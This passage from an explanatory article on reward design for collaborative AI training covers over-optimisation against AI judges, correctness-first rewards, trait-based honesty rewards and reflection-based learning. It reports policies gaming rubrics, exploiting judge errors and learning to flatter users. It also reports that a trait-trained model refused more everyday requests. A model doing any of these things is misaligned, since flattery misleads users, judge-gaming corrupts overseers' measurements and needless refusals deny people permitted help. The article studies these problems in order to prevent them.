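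A policy could also satisfy a rubric for collaboration without collaborating better. If training penalises phrases such as "great question", the policy can drop the phrases and still agree with everything. If training rewards admissions of uncertainty, the policy can add one to every paragraph. Isley and colleagues' deference score is harder to game this way because it depends on the model's verdicts rather than its phrasing.

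### When the score goes up and the work gets worse

*Over-optimisation* means training on a proxy past the point where the quality we want stops improving. At first, the easiest way to raise a judge's score is usually to do better work. If a policy writes muddled stories, writing clearer ones raises its score, and readers like them more too. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining ways to raise its score exploit the judge's mistakes.

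A made-up example shows the shape of the curve. Let $x$ be the length of training in hundreds of steps, $P$ the judge's score and $Q$ the true quality:

$$P = 50 + 6x, \qquad Q = 50 + 8x - x^2$$

| Training steps | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 62 |
| 400 | 74 | 66 |
| 600 | 86 | 62 |
| 800 | 98 | 50 |

True quality rises and then falls as the judge's score increases. By step 800, the judge gives nearly full marks to work that is no better than at the start. The trainer sees only the judge's scores, in the middle column, and can't tell from them that training should have stopped at step 400.

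Ye and Benton looked for this peak in real training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. In each case, the judge was built from the same model as the policy. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, who wouldn't have time to score every attempt. Without expert feedback in training, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied between runs, so a developer can't find it in one run and stop later runs at the same step.

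Their remedy is to stop near the peak and update the judge:

1. The expert grades some of the policy's attempts and explains the grades in writing.
2. A model turns the explanations into a rubric for the judge.
3. The policy trains on the judge's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new attempts. If the grades haven't clearly fallen, training continues.
5. If they have, the expert comments on fresh attempts and the judge gets a new rubric.

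The frequent checks are necessary because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In another version, they fine-tuned the judge on the expert's comments. This judge was harder to fool, so they updated it on a fixed schedule instead of watching for the peak.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result of using the expert's own grades throughout.

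| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics from expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, and nearly all of the gain came before the rubric was first updated. The clearest measurement of rubric gaming in these studies comes from later rounds of story writing, when the judge was already giving the policy close to full marks, even with a new rubric, while the expert's grades stopped rising.

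Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps and didn't report whether their gains would have lasted, so their runs may have ended before a similar decline began. But their rubrics were written for each question from a reference answer, which may have made them harder to game.

The expert's written comments were more useful for training the judge than the grades were. A judge trained to predict only the grades was over-optimised within 200 steps after every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. This is encouraging for collaboration, because people often find it easier to explain what bothered them about a session than to choose between a 6 and a 7.

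The expert's workload would be manageable too. The fine-tuning setup for stories that used the least data began with 3,000 graded attempts and added 1,500 at each update. If an expert takes ten minutes to read a transcript and comment on it, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. But someone reading a transcript knows less about a session than the person who was in it. Ye and Benton also used a language model as the expert and ran each method only once or twice.

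### Putting correctness first

Suppose a trainer scores correctness and rapport separately, each from 0 to 1, and combines them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A correct but rather cold reply gets 1 for correctness and 0.4 for rapport, for a total of 0.58. A charming but wrong reply gets 0 and 0.9, for a higher total of 0.63.

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58, \qquad 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

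The wrong reply gets the higher score, so training would make it more likely. Ranking replies by correctness first, and using rapport only to break ties, puts the correct reply ahead.

Changing the weights would also work. If correctness has weight $w$, the correct reply wins when

$$w + 0.4(1-w) > 0.9(1-w),$$

which means $w$ has to be more than one-third. Any weight above one-half makes a correct reply beat every wrong one, however charming, as long as correctness is either 0 or 1. Between those values, the result depends on how charming the policy learns to be, and weights that looked safe at the start of training may stop being safe.

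Tao and colleagues built a similar rule into a method called HERO, for training models in mathematics. A program first sorts a group of answers into right and wrong. A reward model then ranks the answers within each set, and the method squeezes its scores into a narrow band:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, z & \text{if the program marks the answer wrong} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, z & \text{if it marks it right} \end{cases}$$

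Here $z$ is the answer's position within its own set, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the width of the bands. With both at 0.1, wrong answers get between −0.1 and 0.1 and right ones get between 0.9 and 1.1, so no wrong answer can score higher than a right one.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong, because all the advantages are zero. With HERO, the model can still learn from how those answers are ranked. Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that a program could easily check.

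| Reward | Easy-to-check test problems | Hard-to-check test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Program only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Simply blending the two signals made training unstable. A second model also did better with HERO than with either signal alone, though by only 2 to 3 points when it was trained on the same kind of problems.

Using a rapport score instead of the reward model to rank wrong replies would be a mistake. In mathematics, ranking wrong answers is useful because some are closer to being right, and HERO gained more from ranking the wrong answers than from ranking the right ones. Ranking by rapport would train the policy to make the mistakes people find most pleasant. The narrow band wouldn't prevent this, because standard GRPO scales the small differences back up when every reply in a group is wrong. A trainer could set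 $\alpha$ to zero, so that all wrong replies get the same score, and use rapport to rank only the correct ones.

Putting correctness first also requires an output that can be judged correct or incorrect. Applying the rule to each reply would bring back the problem CollabLLM was designed to solve, because a good clarifying question would rank below a lucky guess. The rule makes more sense for finished work, or for parts of a conversation that a program or a reliable source can check, but neither can check a decision about what someone's personal statement should argue.

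### Rewarding honesty and openness to correction

OpenAI has used written criteria to reward general traits rather than good answers to particular questions. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction, explaining one's reasoning, and concern for human welfare. A language model wrote conversations that test each trait under pressure, in fields from health to engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria.

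In one writing session, the user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the model cited earlier. Under the criteria, the model should withdraw the claim clearly, avoid inventing sources, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on a related illness, and offer only claims that the user can check. A co-author would want all of this, and a judge can find most of it in the transcript.

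These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. The comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

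Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Practice on difficult conversations therefore wasn't enough by itself, and the gains came from the criteria the judge was given.

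The model also became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 1.5%. On a test of whether a model encourages emotional reliance, its score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but refusals on that kind of test rose by 33 percentage points, which may explain part of the improvement. When neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

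Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real ChatGPT traffic. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. These tests are closer to ordinary use than an invented puzzle, but the scores don't measure whether users would have finished their work faster, learned more or stayed in control. A co-author who withdraws a false claim is clearly better than one who defends it, but how much this would improve the final blog post is still unknown.

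### Learning from what went wrong

A score tells a policy that an attempt failed but not why. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, have the policy write down what went wrong before it tries again. The work comes from Microsoft and two universities, and the method has five steps:

1. The policy attempts a task.
2. It receives a score and, where possible, written feedback.
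3. If the attempt went badly, it writes a reflection on how to improve. It can draw on earlier reflections that led to success.
4. It tries again with the reflection in view, and the reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt.
5. Training teaches it to produce successful second attempts straight away, without the reflection.

The tests used two grid puzzles whose rules the policy had to discover and questions that required searching for information. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method's average reward on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, was 0.87, compared with 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the search questions, it was 0.56, compared with 0.45. A second model improved much less on Sokoban, from 0.04 to 0.20.

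Reflection accounted for much of the improvement. When the Qwen model saw its first attempt again with only a general instruction to improve instead of a reflection, it scored 0.59 on Sokoban. Keeping old reflections helped less reliably. The second model did slightly better on Sokoban without them (0.24), and the researchers suggest that a weak model may save wrong lessons and repeat them.

On Microsoft's page about the method, Shi, Chen and colleagues hope that an agent could one day reflect on why a conversation went badly and learn, for example, that one user likes short answers while another wants detailed reasoning. But no people worked with the agent in the study, and moving from puzzles to people is a large step, partly because a person can't be reset for a second attempt the way a Sokoban level can.

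The reflection is also only as good as the score that rewards it. If a user gives a blunt but accurate reply a 4 and a flattering one a 9, the most successful reflection is that this user likes flattery. Ordinary training might need many conversations to learn this, while a policy that reflects could write it down after one. A comment such as "you cut the paragraph about my grandmother, and that was the point" is more useful for reflection. The trainer would then have to reward the second draft for restoring that point, which a judge could check against the comment.
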